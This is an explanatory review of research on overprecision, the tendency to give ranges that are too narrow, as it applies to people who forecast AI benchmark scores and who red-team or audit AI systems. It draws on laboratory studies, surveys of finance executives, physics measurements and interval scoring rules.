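# Overprecision in human evaluators' confidence about AI system behavior

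## What is overprecision, and how is it measured?

Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's estimate or belief is correct. Psychologists study it as a form of overconfidence, and it is easiest to see when people give an estimate as a range. Suppose an evaluator predicts how the next version of an AI model will score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for testing AI systems. The evaluator expects about 40% and gives 35% to 45% as a 90% interval, a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the actual score. The model then scores 50%, which is outside the interval.

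One miss proves little, because someone who gives sound 90% intervals will still miss one time in ten. If the evaluator's ranges miss much more often than that, the evaluator was more confident than the evidence justified. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, describe the error as putting too much probability near a favoured answer, relative to one's accuracy, and so underestimating the chance that the truth is much further away.

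For people who oversee AI systems, the far end of the range often matters more than the middle. A developer might reasonably guess that a model will score 40% on a test of hacking skill, and have safeguards that are adequate for scores up to 45%. If the model scores 50%, the developer has a problem, even though the guess was reasonable.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers long used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguished them with examples from a ten-question quiz. A student who believes she got five answers right, but got three, has overestimated her performance. A student who believes hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself relative to others. If 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but 20 of them scored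 above five, the students as a group are overprecise, meaning too sure of their beliefs.

Those 100 students were too sure that they had done badly. Overprecision can occur in either direction, so an evaluator who is too certain that a model will fail a task makes the same mistake as one who is too certain that it will succeed.

Moore and Healy also measured all three errors in the same people. They gave 82 students 18 quizzes each, some easy and some very hard, and had them assign probabilities to the eleven possible scores, both for themselves and for another participant picked at random. On the hard quizzes, where the average score was 0.71 out of 10, students overestimated their own scores by 0.79 of a point but underrated themselves against the other participant. On the easy quizzes they did the reverse, underestimating their own scores and overrating themselves by comparison. They were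 overprecise at every level of difficulty. Overall, the true score fell inside their ranges 73% of the time, when their own probabilities implied about 90%.

Many older experiments cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In a typical one, participants say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then give the probability that they answered correctly, from 50% to 100%. A participant who is too sure makes both errors with a single number, overestimating their performance and overrating the precision of their knowledge. Moore and Healy found this design in roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation. Asking for a range avoids the problem, because a person can place the range too high or too low and, separately, make it too narrow.

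### Hit rate and calibration

Researchers usually test for overprecision by collecting many ranges and calculating the hit rate, the share that contain the true value. In *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, Haran asked Pittsburgh residents for a low and a high number that they were 90% sure the high temperature a month later would fall between. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right, so a perfectly calibrated person's 90% intervals have a hit rate of 90% in the long run. In laboratory experiments, the hit rate for 90% intervals is often closer to half.

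How many misses are too many? Say an evaluator gives ten 90% intervals for ten benchmark scores, and six of them contain the result. For a calibrated evaluator, each range has a 10% chance of missing. If the questions are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* misses in ten is

C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* ranges miss. That comes to 34.9% for no misses, 38.7% for one, 19.4% for two and 5.7% for three. Together these make 98.7%, which leaves about 1.3% for four misses or more. A calibrated evaluator would therefore do as badly as six hits, or worse, about once in 78 attempts. Bad luck is possible but overprecision is a much better bet.

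Eight hits out of ten would be only weak evidence of overprecision, since an evaluator with calibrated 90% intervals gets eight or fewer about 26% of the time. Detecting a milder bias takes a longer record. The same evaluator would get eighty or fewer hits out of a hundred only about 0.2% of the time.

All of this assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI often are not. If the ten benchmarks all test the same new model, and its developer has found a better training method, that one surprise can push every score above its range. In the extreme case, where the ten ranges always hit or miss together, a calibrated evaluator would have a 10% chance of missing all ten. Ten misses would then provide no more information than one. Interpreting a hit rate therefore requires knowing how many separate surprises could have caused the misses.

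Researchers also disagree about whether a low hit rate shows poor reasoning. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Kevin Dorst (2023) argues that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were, and so to how they might do better, but a flawed guide to how rational those judgments were. Dorst makes the argument for yes-or-no questions and suggests that it carries over to ranges. It is a fair reason not to treat a low hit rate as proof of sloppy thinking. The error still matters to anyone who relied on the range, because safeguards built for a score of 45% are inadequate at 50% whether or not the forecaster reasoned well.

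Many predictions about AI are about whether something will happen, such as whether a model will complete a task or refuse a request. For these predictions, the equivalent of a range that is too narrow is a probability too close to 0% or 100%. Events that someone calls 90% likely, for example, happen less than 90% of the time. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) tested for this in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, using 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events. They took the outcome each forecaster thought most likely, grouped forecasts with similar confidence, and counted how often each group was right. Forecasts made with 95% confidence were right 90% of the time, while those made with 100% confidence were right only 84% of the time.

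A forecast can be well calibrated without being useful. Moore and colleagues give the example of a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain there every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

### The interval score

Evaluators can easily game hit rate with ranges in the same way. On a benchmark scored from 0 to 100, the range 0 to 100 always contains the score. To look calibrated rather than merely cautious, an evaluator can give that range nine times and then give 0 to 1 for a model that will obviously score around 50. The hit rate is then exactly 90%, even though none of the ten ranges is useful.

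The remedy is a scoring rule, a formula that grades a probabilistic forecast, with a charge for width. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain one such rule, the interval score, for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. For a 90% interval it is

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

Lower is better. The 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the probability that a 90% interval leaves outside its ends. For a 50% interval the multiplier would be only 4, because a miss is much less of an embarrassment to someone who claimed 50% confidence. Here is how the rule grades four 90% intervals when the model's score turns out to be 50:

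| Range | Width | Distance outside | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 25 to 60 | 35 | 0 | 35 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 to 45 | 10 | 5 | 110 |

The evaluator from the opening example, who gave a range of 35 to 45, scores slightly worse than someone who made no attempt to predict anything. A narrow range scores very well if it contains the outcome, but a miss of five points is enough to cancel that advantage. The trickster, who gives nine ranges of 0 to 100 and one of 0 to 1, averages about 188 if every outcome is 50.

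A penalty of 20 points for each point by which the outcome misses the range makes an evaluator's honest 90% interval the best range to submit. Suppose an evaluator is deciding whether to raise the top of a range by one point. The extra width always adds one penalty point, but it avoids 20 if the outcome lies beyond the new top. Raising the top is therefore worthwhile only while the evaluator thinks the chance of an outcome up there is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. The same reasoning applies to the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster's best strategy is to state their real beliefs. The Brier score, which uses the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, is a proper rule for yes-or-no forecasts.

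A poor interval score does not by itself prove overprecision, because a range that is wide enough but centred in the wrong place also scores badly. Bracher and colleagues give an example in which hit rate and score favour different forecasts. Two statistical models forecast American flu levels a week ahead during the 2016–17 season, with ranges of similar width. One model's 80% intervals contained the result 88% of the time, and the other's contained it every time. The first looks better calibrated by hit rate, since 88% is nearer to 80%, but the second had the better (lower) average score, 0.25 against 0.35, on a version of the rule that combines intervals at many confidence levels. Hit rate is the more direct check on whether people claim too much certainty, while the score is better for deciding whose forecasts to use.

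The score is also in the units of whatever the forecaster predicted, so it makes no sense to average a score of 35 on a question about benchmark percentages with a score of 35 on a question about dollars of revenue. Hit rates have no units, which is one reason researchers keep using them despite the loophole.

### Who evaluates AI systems, and what they predict

The term "evaluator" covers people with different jobs. Forecasters predict where AI as a whole is going. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. For one question, panelists predicted the length of the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the best model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026.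 METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks this measure. In another wave of the panel, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, participants predicted the best score on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert predicted 14% for 2026.

Testing for overprecision requires the ends of each person's range, because a median can turn out to be wrong without showing how sure the forecaster was. Published summaries often give only the median. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which invites predictions of quantities such as benchmark scores and company revenues, the group forecast is the median of each person's own median. Even when the ranges are available, it may take decades to check them. Assuming human-level AI arrives this century, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put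 a 25% chance on it arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance on it arriving by 2065.

Researchers inside and outside AI companies make narrower predictions, such as whether a particular system will succeed at a particular task or how often it will fail once it has millions of users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to draw out a bad response, then use the highest of those probabilities to predict failure rates for up to a thousand times as many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a given query. Repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful answer to many queries that had looked safe after a single try. Both projects use statistical methods to produce their estimates, but a person still has to decide how far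 to trust them and can be overprecise in doing so.

Some predictions concern harm more directly. In December 2024, a researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence registered forecasts for the end of 2025. Four of them were about the risk categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to grade how dangerous its models' abilities are.

Red-teamers deliberately try to make an AI system behave badly to find its weaknesses. Auditors systematically examine a system or a developer's safety claims about it. Both reach conclusions that imply a forecast, such as that no serious weakness remains, but they do not have to give a range or a probability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a ladder of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of leading AI companies. These levels express how much a conclusion can be relied on, but they cannot be scored as hits or misses unless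 someone attaches probabilities to them. No published study appears to have measured how often red-teamers' or auditors' ranges contain the truth. Most of the evidence comes from people who forecast benchmark scores, and their hit rates cannot substitute for those of auditors who approve models.

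## How strong is overprecision, and do experts escape it?

### The laboratory experiments

In the experiments that founded this line of research, published in 1982, Alpert and Raiffa asked people to give ranges for quantities they could only estimate, such as the number of eggs produced in a year. Many researchers have since used the same design. According to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008), 90% intervals in this literature typically contain the true value between 30% and 60% of the time.

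Overprecision persists even when people are asked for near-certainty. 98% intervals should miss the true answer 2% of the time, but a review for the US Climate Change Science Program, CCSP (2008), reports miss rates from 5% to 50% in studies that asked for them.

These hit rates imply that the ranges are much too narrow. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the truth half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. If an evaluator predicts that a model will score 35% to 45%, and ranges like that contain the true score half the time, the 90% range should have been about 28% to 52%.

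Part of the effect could be a statistical illusion. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, warned that some common analyses mix up real bias with effects that are inevitable when judgments are imperfect. Suppose people have no bias towards narrow ranges, but half of their ranges come out twice as wide as they should be and the other half come out half as wide. The narrow ranges lose many hits. The wide ones gain few, since they can't do better than 100%. On the bell-curve assumption, the overall hit rate for 90% intervals drops to about 79%. That is a noticeable fall, but random error of this size is nowhere near enough to explain a hit rate of 50%. Klayman and colleagues ran three experiments with methods meant to separate bias from such effects, and Moore and Healy list their work among the studies in which 90% intervals contained the answer less than half the time. (People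 who choose between two possible answers are much less overconfident, according to *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), by Soll and Klayman.)

People seem to be partly aware that their ranges are too narrow. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment in which Teigen and Jørgensen asked participants for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain, then asked them how often those intervals would contain the true value. The participants gave much lower figures, such as 50%, which is close to how often such intervals usually contain it.

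### Experts and novices

Most of these experiments asked undergraduates trivia questions. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether people who know the subject do better, using 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 professionals from the information technology industry. Everyone gave 90% intervals for the same 40 questions, half about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. Participants read in the instructions that they should expect about four misses.

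On questions with a percentage as the answer, the experts' ranges contained the true value 44% of the time and the novices' ranges 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts did know more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth. But their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On questions about quantities, such as how many undergraduates were enrolled, the experts did slightly better, at 43% against 36%. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that this gap came from the enormous numbers in the IT questions, where the true values averaged over 27 billion and the students struggled to make their ranges wide enough.

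Expertise can still be useful when experts and novices have equal hit rates. Suppose a novice's 90% range is 30 points wide and misses the outcome by 5 points, while an expert's is 15 points wide and misses by 2.5. The interval score, which penalizes both width and misses, is 130 for the novice and 65 for the expert. It is sensible to prefer the expert's range, but a mistake to believe that it had a 90% chance of containing the outcome.

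People tend to expect experts' ranges to contain the right answer more often than novices' ranges. McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to another 136 students and asked them to predict the hit rates of both groups. The students expected 48% from novices, which was close, and 75% from experts, which was much too high. A manager who relies on a specialist's range may be making the same error.

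The IT professionals are probably the group in this research most like the engineers who test AI systems. The comparison is limited because they answered questions about industry facts, which is a different task from predicting how a new system will behave. Still, McKenzie and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Russo and Schoemaker collected 90% and 95% intervals from advertising, petroleum and money management professionals, whose hit rates were typically 40% to 60%. Önkal and colleagues asked currency experts and well-informed novices to predict exchange rates a day and a week ahead. The experts made better point predictions, but both groups' 90% intervals had hit rates between 40% and 56%.

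Financial auditors did much better. When Tomassini and colleagues asked them about the account balances in financial statements, their 98% intervals contained the true figure 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were if anything too wide. There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to people who audit AI developers. The researchers gave the auditors detailed training in probability distributions and let them revise their answers after further review. The study also had no comparison group of novices, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from being an auditor.

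### Finance chiefs and the stock market

In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers of American companies, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked the executives to predict the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index, which the executives follow closely. The executives also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding, which together form an 80% interval. Only 36.3% of the more than 13,300 intervals contained the actual return.

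The sample provides less evidence than its size suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same number. In the survey from the first quarter of 2008, none of the 280 executives gave a range that contained the actual return of −47.2%. The forty quarterly surveys asked about overlapping years, so they cover only about ten separate years of stock market history, and one crash can greatly lower the hit rate.

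The widths of the ranges are better evidence of overprecision. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past one-year returns covered 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the executives gave a range at least that wide. Executives who could predict the market well could justify a range narrower than the historical one, but these executives plainly could not, since their hit rate was only 59% even in the calmest quarters. Ben-David and colleagues also found that executives lowered the bottom of their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not by enough, so the ranges did worst when uncertainty was highest.

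Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020), in *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, added later surveys, in which the hit rate fell to 24.0%. Over the whole period, the executives' average forecast and the average return were both about 5.0%, so the executives were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall. Their ranges were too narrow to allow for how far returns in individual years differ from the average.

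Many executives answered repeatedly, and Boutros and colleagues found that after a miss they widened their next range by almost 15%, or about 2 points on a range that had been 12.3 points wide. At that rate, they would need about nine misses to reach the 40.6 points that the longer historical record suggests. But their adjustments shrank with repeated misses, from 3 points after the first to an estimated zero by the ninth. The executives whose early ranges were worst calibrated also adjusted least, widening by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for those who started out best calibrated.

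### Physicists' error bars

Physicists have often set their error bars too narrow, though they might be expected to do better than finance chiefs because they measure things that already exist and have formal methods for calculating how far off a measurement might be. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff examined the history of measurements of constants such as the speed of light. They found that newer, more precise values often fell outside the error bars physicists had put on the older ones.

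In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) made a similar check on about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey paired measurements of the same quantity and divided the gap between them by their combined uncertainty. If scientists judge their uncertainties correctly and errors follow a bell curve, this ratio should be above 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never above 5.

| Field | Pairs with a ratio above 2 | Pairs with a ratio above 5 |
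|---|---|---|
| Expected from a bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

Physicists do far better than students guessing at egg production. Their results agree about 84% of the time, when they should agree 95% of the time. Extreme disagreements are more worrying, because in particle physics a gap that should appear in about one in 1.7 million pairs of results appears in about one in 40. Using a reasonably good error bar to estimate the chance of a very large surprise will therefore give an answer that is too low by a factor of tens of thousands. This is a problem for AI safety, where people often want to rule out very large surprises.

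The last row of the table comes from exercises in which several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of a divided archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. Their results disagreed more than those in any other row. Bailey notes that researchers in physics and medicine usually have some expectation of the result, which may influence supposedly independent work. If so, that influence explains some of the better agreement in those fields.

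Bailey also describes how a careful team missed a source of error. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, nobody considered that local trains could affect measurements of the mass of a particle called the Z boson. Better monitoring revealed unexpected changes in the accelerator's magnetic field, which physicists eventually traced to electric current leaking from the railway and flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe.

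### Age and differences between people

Overprecision does not seem to decrease with age. Prims and Moore (2017), in *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, ran five studies with participants aged 18 to 94. In three of them, participants estimated the area of an irregular shape and gave what amounted to a 90% interval. The intervals contained the true area 20%, 38.8% and 28.8% of the time, and older participants did no better or worse than younger ones.

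On other measures, older people were somewhat more certain. They spread their probabilities less widely when predicting how other participants had scored on a test of guessing people's weight, although the correlation with age was weak (0.11). This extra certainty wasn't always a mistake, because in some of the studies participants as a whole had spread their probabilities too widely. Older people were also more confident that they had guessed their own scores correctly, a judgment on which participants in general were overconfident. In the fourth study, participants were on average 34% sure of the score they gave for themselves, but only 12% of them were right.

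If some people are reliably more overprecise than others, an organisation could choose its evaluators accordingly. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) found some support for this. In the study, 381 baseball fans did three unrelated tasks and spread probabilities over the scores that other participants might have got. People who were very certain on one task tended to be very certain on the others, with an average correlation of 0.68, and the pattern partly persisted ten months later. But everyone's answers on a task were compared with the same true spread of scores, so the study mainly demonstrates a stable habit of being certain and doesn't establish that the same people are wrong to be certain each time.

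In another study, Li and colleagues measured certainty about a single estimate in four ways: a rating scale, a bet, a 90% interval and a full probability distribution. The average correlation between these measures was only 0.11, so someone who bets boldly may still give a wide interval. When they simulated people with coherent beliefs and a similar amount of random noise, the average correlation was 0.46.

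Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, take the opposite view. They accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest, but argue that the measures share a common core that is stable over short and long periods. The disagreement is partly about how strong a pattern has to be before it counts as a trait. It matters less for choosing evaluators, because modest correlations make any single test a poor screening tool, and a record of the ranges a person has given on similar questions is more direct evidence.

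### What weather forecasters have

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception to this pattern. Murphy and Winkler found that American forecasters' stated confidence matched results well, and other researchers have found little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts Murphy and Winkler's forecasters, who know how much they know, with the experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, whose confidence others should discount.

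These groups all get practice with feedback. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every morning gets 365 outcomes a year, usually within a day, and answers almost the same question each time. After a few months, the forecaster can count how many of the days marked "80%" were wet. Prims and Moore conclude that a lot of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that life rarely provides it. Police officers, for example, grow more confident at spotting lies over their careers, but they may wait years for a trial verdict, and the verdict might not settle whether the suspect lied.

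Like weather forecasters, the finance chiefs faced the same question each time, and it had a clear answer, but they waited a year for each answer and got at most four a year. Forecasters in the geopolitical competition described earlier faced a wide variety of questions with clear outcomes, and they came fairly close to good calibration.

Many AI evaluators get less feedback to learn from than either group. A forecast of the best benchmark score at the end of the year can be checked only once, and by the next year models may be so close to full marks that forecasters have to switch to a different test. Red-teamers and auditors are closer to the police officer's position. If a red-teamer reports that a model has no serious weakness, the only clear feedback comes when someone finds one. If nobody does, the report could be right, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Routine testing is more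 promising, because someone who runs the same tests on every new version of a model could write down a predicted range before each run and would soon have a record long enough to check.

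## Why do people set their ranges too narrowly?

Frequent feedback seems to keep weather forecasters well calibrated, but that doesn't explain why most people's ranges are too narrow to begin with. Psychologists have four main explanations. People may stay too close to their best guess, rely on a handful of remembered cases, prefer an informative answer to a safe one, or overlook ways they could be wrong. More than one could be true. The right remedy depends on the cause, since helping someone remember more cases would do little if they gave a narrow range to sound useful.

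### Staying too close to the best guess

In the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman blamed narrow ranges on anchoring, the tendency of a starting number to pull later estimates towards itself. Someone giving a range for a benchmark score first thinks of a likely score, say 40%. They then move up and down from it to find the ends of the range, and stop too soon in both directions.

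People may stop adjusting away from an anchor early for several reasons. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), they may settle for the first value that seems plausible enough. The anchor may also distort their sense of scale, so that 1,000 pounds seems unreasonably heavy for a giraffe to someone who has just been thinking about 15 pounds. The paper itself proposes that people avoid extreme answers. An evaluator who expects 40% might be similarly reluctant to write down 75%, even as the top of a range.

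If anchoring were the main cause, people who state a best guess first should give narrower ranges than people who don't. Yaniv and Foster (1997) provide an indirect test in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*. They asked different groups the same 42 general knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest. One group gave 95% intervals, while another gave a best guess followed by a plus-or-minus error. The widths were about the same, and the hit rates were 43% and 45%. This doesn't rule out anchoring, since people asked only for a range may think of a best guess anyway.

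Soll and colleagues asked 594 online participants to spread probabilities over the possible answers to questions such as how long a randomly chosen worker in a particular American city takes to commute. They told about half of the participants the correct median. If anchoring makes ranges too narrow, an explicit starting number should have strengthened the pull towards the middle, but these participants spread their probabilities about as widely as the others. They were better calibrated only because their answers were better centred. Anchoring may still play some part, but it seems unlikely to be the main cause.

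### Relying on a few remembered cases

Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed a different explanation, called naive sampling, in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). They argue that people describe the cases they know about accurately, but treat those few cases as if they showed the full spread of possibilities.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, illustrate the process with the population of Burma. Someone who doesn't know the figure remembers that Burma is in Asia, thinks of a few Asian countries whose populations they know, and bases a range on those. The range is too narrow because it is based on so few figures, even though the person reads those figures correctly.

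Suppose the person recalls four comparable countries and uses the lowest and highest populations as the ends of the range. If Burma is equally likely to hold any position in a ranking of all five countries, it has a 2-in-5 chance of being the smallest or the largest and so falling outside the range. The range will therefore contain the answer only 60% of the time, even though it feels as if it covers everything.

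An evaluator who uses statistics can make a similar mistake. Suppose the last four versions of a model raised its score on a benchmark by 4, 7, 9 and 12 points. The average gain is 8 points, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 3.4. In a bell curve, 90% of cases lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the evaluator predicts a gain of 8 plus or minus 5.5 points, or 2.5 to 13.5.

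Even if all the gains do come from the same bell curve, ranges calculated this way will contain the next gain only about 76% of the time. The average of four cases is rarely the true average, and the spread of four cases is often smaller than the true spread. Statisticians allow for both problems by calculating

*t* = (new case − sample average) / (*s* × √(1 + 1/4)),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the four cases and the 1/4 allows for error in their average. This quantity follows a known curve, the *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a bell curve. The evaluator's range contains the new case when *t* is between −1.47 and 1.47 (1.645 divided by √1.25), and that happens 76% of the time. A real 90% interval would need to extend 2.63 standard deviations each way, giving a range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 17.

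The 76% figure also assumes that the evaluator calculated the standard deviation with the usual formula, which divides the sum of the squared distances from the average by three instead of four. Dividing by three corrects for the fact that cases lie closer to their own average than to the true one. People who judge the spread by eye have no reason to make this correction, and without it the hit rate falls to about 71%.

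The same calculations for other numbers of remembered cases give these hit rates:

| Cases remembered | Range from lowest to highest | Average ± 1.645 standard deviations | The same, without the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 59% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 71% | 64% |
| 4 | 60% | 76% | 71% |
| 10 | 82% | 85% | 83% |

Laboratory hit rates are usually lower than the table's rate for four remembered cases, so such a small sample could explain much of the shortfall but probably not all of it. The table also overstates hit rates for people who forecast AI, because it assumes that the next case will come from the same distribution as the remembered ones. For example, four gains made with one training method may be a poor guide to the first gain made with another.

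A more distinctive prediction of naive sampling is that people should be better at judging a range than at producing one. Someone judging another person's range can check what share of their own remembered cases falls inside it, and that share will be roughly right on average, whereas someone producing a range fits it to the cases they happen to remember.

Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Half produced 120 ranges each for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other half saw those ranges and estimated the probability that each was correct. This second group was significantly less overconfident than the first. When it then produced its own ranges, it was about as overconfident as the first group.

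The model predicted almost no overconfidence, but the judges were still overconfident by about 10 percentage points. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have remembered some of the same countries. If so, asking a colleague to check a forecast provides little independent evidence when both evaluators remember the same four model releases.

Other support comes from four experiments on single best guesses by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013). Participants sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely. This would be strange if they consulted everything they knew, but it is less strange if they drew a few cases from memory and happened to draw odd ones. A model in which short-term memory limits the sample predicted the guesses better than one in which people store a picture of the whole distribution.

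A limit on short-term memory might also explain why the IT professionals in McKenzie and colleagues' study had hit rates so close to the students'. Hansson and colleagues expected experts to be better calibrated because they presumably have larger samples. But an expert who knows a hundred cases may still bring only a few to mind at once, in which case writing them all down would help more than just knowing them.

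### Preferring an informative answer

Yaniv and Foster think people give narrow ranges partly because other people want them. In one of their earlier studies, respondents compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: 140 to 150, and 50 to 300. The respondents knew the correct answer was 159, which only the second range contains, yet 90% preferred the first.

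That preference makes sense in conversation. A range of 50 to 300 is correct but almost useless, while 140 to 150 misses by only nine. Yaniv and Foster add that being informative is rewarded sooner than being accurate, because listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but may not find out for months whether it was accurate. An evaluator who tells a manager that a model will score between 35% and 45% therefore looks more competent than one who says 10% to 90%, at least until the results arrive.

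If conversational habits determine the width of a range, asking for a high level of confidence should make little difference. Yaniv and Foster asked a third group to answer their 42 questions as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, by choosing a range from scales marked in coarser or finer units. These ranges were about as wide as the 95% intervals. They contained the correct answer 55% of the time, or 46% excluding answers that marked the entire scale.

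Teigen and Jørgensen (2005), in *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, found the same insensitivity more directly. Across five experiments, the width of people's ranges hardly changed with the requested confidence level, whether the researchers expressed it in numbers or in words. As a result, people were very overconfident when asked for 90% intervals and less so for 50% intervals.

A 90% interval should be much wider than a 50% interval. If someone gives the same range for both, the ranges can't both be direct reports of a single set of beliefs. Identical ranges are also a problem for the naive sampling explanation, because a person who consults remembered cases should use more extreme ones for a higher confidence level. Hansson and colleagues found that ranges did widen as the requested confidence rose, but their participants answered at all three confidence levels, which may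 have prompted them to make the ranges different.

Yaniv and Foster calculated how many times wider each person's 95% intervals would have had to be to achieve a 95% hit rate. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. Someone who estimates the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have to widen that range to 80 to 380 million at a factor of 5. At a factor of 17, the bottom of the range would be below zero. The factors are so large because some ranges missed by a wide margin. In about one answer in eighteen, the distance between the true value and the range's midpoint was more than ten times the range's width.

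The widths were still informative, because people gave wider ranges for questions on which they made larger errors. The typical distance from the midpoint to the truth was about equal to the width of the range, so Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of the size of the error. By that rule, a forecast of 35% to 45% means roughly 40%, with a typical error of about ten points.

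### Is a narrow range a reasonable answer?

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, offer a philosophical defence of answers that are informative but probably wrong. In their example, a student named Latif is choosing between four law schools. Judging by past applicants, there is a 38% chance that he will pick Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go and "not Yale" is a strange one, even though "not Yale" has a 62% chance of being correct. They conclude that a good guess balances the chance of being right against how many possibilities it rules out, and that people can reasonably strike this balance differently.

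A narrow range can be a good guess for the same reason. The theory also fits the finding that people judge ranges better than they produce them, because what counts as informative depends on the question. "35% to 45%" rules out more possible scores than "20% to 60%". But if the question is how likely the model is to score above 45%, "95% likely" is no more specific than "70% likely", so people have no reason to exaggerate. Naive sampling predicts the same difference, so the finding doesn't favor either explanation.

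A habit that works well in conversation may explain why people set narrow ranges without making those ranges correct. The researchers asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth, not a guess, and McKenzie and colleagues even told participants how many misses to expect. Dorst and Mandelkern discuss a different apparent error, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. They argue that this is often not a mistake, and that when it is, it is an easy one to understand. The same seems true of narrow ranges.

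A more serious problem for the idea that people narrow their ranges to be informative is that overprecision also appears when nobody asks for a range. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, people gave single estimates, and the consequences of guessing too high or too low varied. If underestimating a model's hacking ability is much worse than overestimating it, a sensible evaluator reports a figure above their best guess, and goes further above it the less certain they are. Participants adjusted less than their actual knowledge justified, as if they were too sure of their estimates. Soll and colleagues' participants assigned probabilities to fixed categories instead of choosing a range, and earned bonuses under a proper scoring rule, yet their confidence was about 10 percentage points too high on average.

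Cevolani and Coraci, in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation*, defend narrow ranges differently, arguing that people may be trying to get as close to the truth as possible. They score a range by the average distance between the truth and every point in the range. One of Yaniv and Foster's questions was about US federal spending on education, which was $22.5 billion in 1987. About 80% of respondents preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion to one of $20–40 billion, even though only the wider range contained the true figure. The narrow range also does better on Cevolani and Coraci's measure, with a closeness of 0.96 against 0.92.

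Cevolani and Coraci's measure favours narrow ranges too strongly. A range's expected score is the average of the scores of its points, so no range can score higher than the best single point. In their simulation with a bell curve centred on 30, the best answer is 30. The theory might explain why people prefer narrow estimates, but not why they would give a range at all. Cevolani and Coraci have so far compared it with older data and simulations, and they say it still needs an experimental test.

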